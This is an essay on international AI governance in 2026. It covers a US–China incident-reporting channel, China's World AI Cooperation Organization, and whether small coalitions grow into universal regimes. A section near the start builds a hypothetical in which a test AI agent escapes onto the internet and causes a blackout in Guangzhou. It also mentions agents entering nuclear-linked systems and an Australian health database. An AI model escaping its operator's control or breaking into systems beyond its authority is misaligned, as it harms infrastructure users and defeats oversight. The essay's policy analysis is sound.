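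The leaders therefore discussed AI in November, which might count as an "exchange" if the term is read generously. There is no public confirmation that officials held a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to meet again there.

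### An escaped agent and the incident channel

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes onto the internet and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers, and part of Guangzhou loses electricity. An engineer in California sees the unusual traffic and stops the test.

At this point the US government does not know about the incident. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that some recent break-ins by AI came to light only because companies reported them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, not to the federal government. Unless the company contacts the federal government voluntarily, the channel might be useless for two weeks. The company's lawyers might prefer to wait, because the report could become evidence against it.

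If the company calls promptly, an official in Washington still has to decide whether a local power cut is serious enough to report. A published threshold would make the decision easier. Without one, a cautious official could wait for more evidence while Chinese investigators traced the attack to the United States.

A useful warning would include when the agent entered, which addresses it used and how to lock it out. Explaining how to lock it out might reveal a software flaw that American companies had not yet fixed, or one that American spies were using. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That would be a sensible start, but it might not be enough to remove the agent in this case.

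Chinese officials then have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could also blame an escaped agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that they first consider an accident and an attack equally likely. If they think Washington would send a prompt, useful warning after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks, the warning raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%. If they think Washington would send it equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 50%. The two governments should therefore use the channel routinely for minor incidents, because a record of honest warnings would make later ones more believable.

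China would probably ask for the agent's logs and for proof that the company had shut down every copy. The governments have published nothing that obliges the United States to provide either. If the agent had also copied itself to a server in Brazil, someone would have to contact the Brazilian government separately. The channel would not have covered the OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian health database in June 2026, because Australia is not part of it.

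Even a basic communication channel could prevent a disaster. Al-Sayed worries that an agent could enter military systems connected to nuclear weapons, because American nuclear policy leaves open a nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks. A credible call to explain that the intruder was an escaped agent could then matter more than all the other agreements combined.

Al-Sayed's precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. They work around the clock and send short, standardized messages about actions that arms-control treaties cover. But those messages mostly concern a government's own weapons, which it knows about, while private companies run frontier AI. Al-Sayed concludes that an AI version would be pointless unless governments also regulated the companies. That is too strong, since companies sometimes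 report voluntarily, but a legal duty to report within hours would make the channel far more reliable.

A 1986 treaty adopted after the Chernobyl accident offers a better model for defining an incident. It requires governments to notify countries that may be affected when radioactive material from a nuclear accident has crossed, or may cross, a border and could threaten safety there. For AI, the test could be whether an AI system has acted outside its operator's authority and has entered, or may enter, an important computer system in the other country. Officials could apply this test quickly, without knowing why the AI system acted or whether it was an AGI.

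A communication channel between governments also works only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary tried to telephone his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Neither government has publicly promised to reply to an AI alert within a set time.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than the other three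 arrangements.

China describes the AI cooperation organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its known powers are limited. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no power to license models, inspect data centres or punish members. The organisation's main purpose seems to be helping countries that have little AI of their own. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

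Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its proposed design with 14 other international bodies, laws and declarations on AI. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored how strongly each one emphasised various principles and calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

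The researchers scored each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, so totals could range from −2 to +3. WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, counted together, 0. Among the arrangements open to every state, WAICO and the Chinese initiative it grew out of scored highest, followed by UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics with +1. Guey and colleagues place UNESCO nearer the centre because it combines development with human rights, and conclude that WAICO fills a gap left by existing organisations.

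On this index, an organisation that cared a lot about both development and safety could score the same as one that cared about neither. The researchers based WAICO's score on founding statements, in which a new organisation can promise almost anything, so the scores are better evidence of how China wants governments to see WAICO than of what WAICO will do.

Guey and colleagues also gave each arrangement up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and WAICO scored one. They finished their draft a month before the signing, so a new score should be higher, but the most important questions are still who will pay and how members will vote. If China pays for nearly everything, smaller members may struggle to oppose it even if every country has one vote.

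WAICO matters for AGI mainly because China belongs to it. Chinese officials might accept common tests more readily from an organisation in Shanghai than from one designed by Western governments. But WAICO exists to spread AI and so has little reason to restrict it. To become relevant to AGI, it would need a safety programme with access to China's most capable models, and no such programme is known.

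### Arguments for and against small groups

Small groups are easier to assemble. A group of *n* governments contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might disagree, which is one pair for the United States and China, 36 for the nine governments in the Paris call, and 18,528 for all 193 UN members. This exaggerates the UN's problem, because governments there usually negotiate in blocs, but nine leaders can still settle a text much faster than 193.

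The United States and China went from Bessent's proposal to an announced agreement in less than a week, but two months later they had still not publicly defined what counts as an incident. Speed depends on more than the size of the group. An agreement open to every country can also be quick when the subject is narrow and the danger is obvious, as when governments adopted the Chernobyl notification treaty five months after the accident.

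A better argument for small groups is that nearly all the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement that both countries kept would do more to limit dangerous development than one among the other 191 UN members. But the two agree on very little. The US government rejects global governance of AI, and the September deal provides for only one automatic step in an emergency, the sending of a message, which might not work.

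Groups of states without the United States can still use their markets to influence American companies, as supporters of a framework convention hope to do. Five G7 countries signed the Finland–Norway call, the Paris call or both, but neither call commits them to keeping untested models off the market.

The first objection to small groups is that they leave out people who would face the same consequences if an AGI escaped human control. The two calls together have signatures from 24 countries, including three in Africa (Kenya, Sierra Leone and South Africa) and none in Latin America. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table". This criticism also applies to WAICO, which has 29 founding members, although its membership is supposed to be open.

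Supporters can reply that excluded countries lose nothing when two rivals agree to warn each other about accidents. This is convincing for the incident channel but much less so for common standards, because a company in Nigeria or Brazil might have to meet those standards to sell abroad even though its government never discussed them. The same objection would apply more strongly to Belfield's allied partnership.

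Rival groups could also weaken each other's rules. If the Paris signatories and WAICO each began certifying AI systems, a developer that failed a demanding test in one group could get a certificate from the other and sell to its members. Each group would then have a reason to relax its tests to attract developers. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as an example of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied governments build a new institution instead of working only through the old ones.

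Kazakhstan signed both the Finland–Norway call and the WAICO agreement, so the split is not complete. Its president praised WAICO in Shanghai two months before he joined the call. Countries like Kazakhstan could press both groups to accept the same test results. They will have little influence over the United States or China, but they could at least keep technical standards from diverging needlessly.

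### Whether small groups become universal

Some of the most successful international regimes began with a minority of countries.

| Regime | First members | Later reach | What countries gained by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, 1947 | 23 | 166 members of its successor, the World Trade Organization | Lower tariffs on their exports |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | 7 | 48 | A say in the rules for nuclear exports |
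| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 24 countries and the European Economic Community | Every UN member | Trade in controlled chemicals, and later money to replace them |
| Financial Action Task Force, 1989 | 16 | About 40 members, with standards that more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow | Easier access to foreign banks |

These examples are a favourable selection, because people remember the groups that grew. The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 members and had 44 when it merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, but China never joined. Guey and colleagues classify it as a body that admits members based on their values.

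In the cases that came closest to universal reach, outsiders had a practical reason to follow the rules. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, then created a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries change their industries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks check customers from those countries more closely. Its rules have spread widely even though most countries are not full members.

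Moral pressure alone has a more mixed record. Canada and other willing governments led negotiations for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, China and Russia stayed out. Finland, now a leader of the AI call, withdrew in January 2026 because it feared Russia. A coalition on AI could likewise lose members if they came to see restraint as a military disadvantage.

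None of the four AI agreements yet gives outsiders much reason to join. A country that signs either call gets no computing power, test results or guaranteed market access. WAICO may offer training and technology, which could attract many poorer countries but would not by themselves persuade the United States to join. The Paris repository could provide a stronger incentive if only members could see the sensitive findings, but this would withhold safety information from other countries that might need it.

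Getting every country to join an agreement could also take too long. The Montreal Protocol took 22 years to reach every UN member, and Glenn expects self-improving AGI within two to five years. However, an agreement on AGI might not need every country. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere began with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and it greatly reduced such tests, although France and China continued them for years. A similar agreement on AGI would have to include the United States and China from the start.

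The incident channel seems the best candidate for expansion because it already includes both of them. Adding a country would give the others another source of warnings without requiring anyone to accept a global regulator. Britain, France, India and Japan could join first. In the Paris call, all of them except India recognised the value of classifying incidents the same way. Messages about attacks on military systems could stay between the governments concerned, while every country received a summary of other incidents.

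Britain may get a chance to propose something like this during its coming G20 presidency. According to Stanciuc, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement then, though the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The Center on International Cooperation suggests the like-minded coalitions and the US–China deal might eventually come together in UN processes. The Global Dialogue could host that discussion without having authority over any of the groups, and countries outside them could then ask to receive the warnings too.
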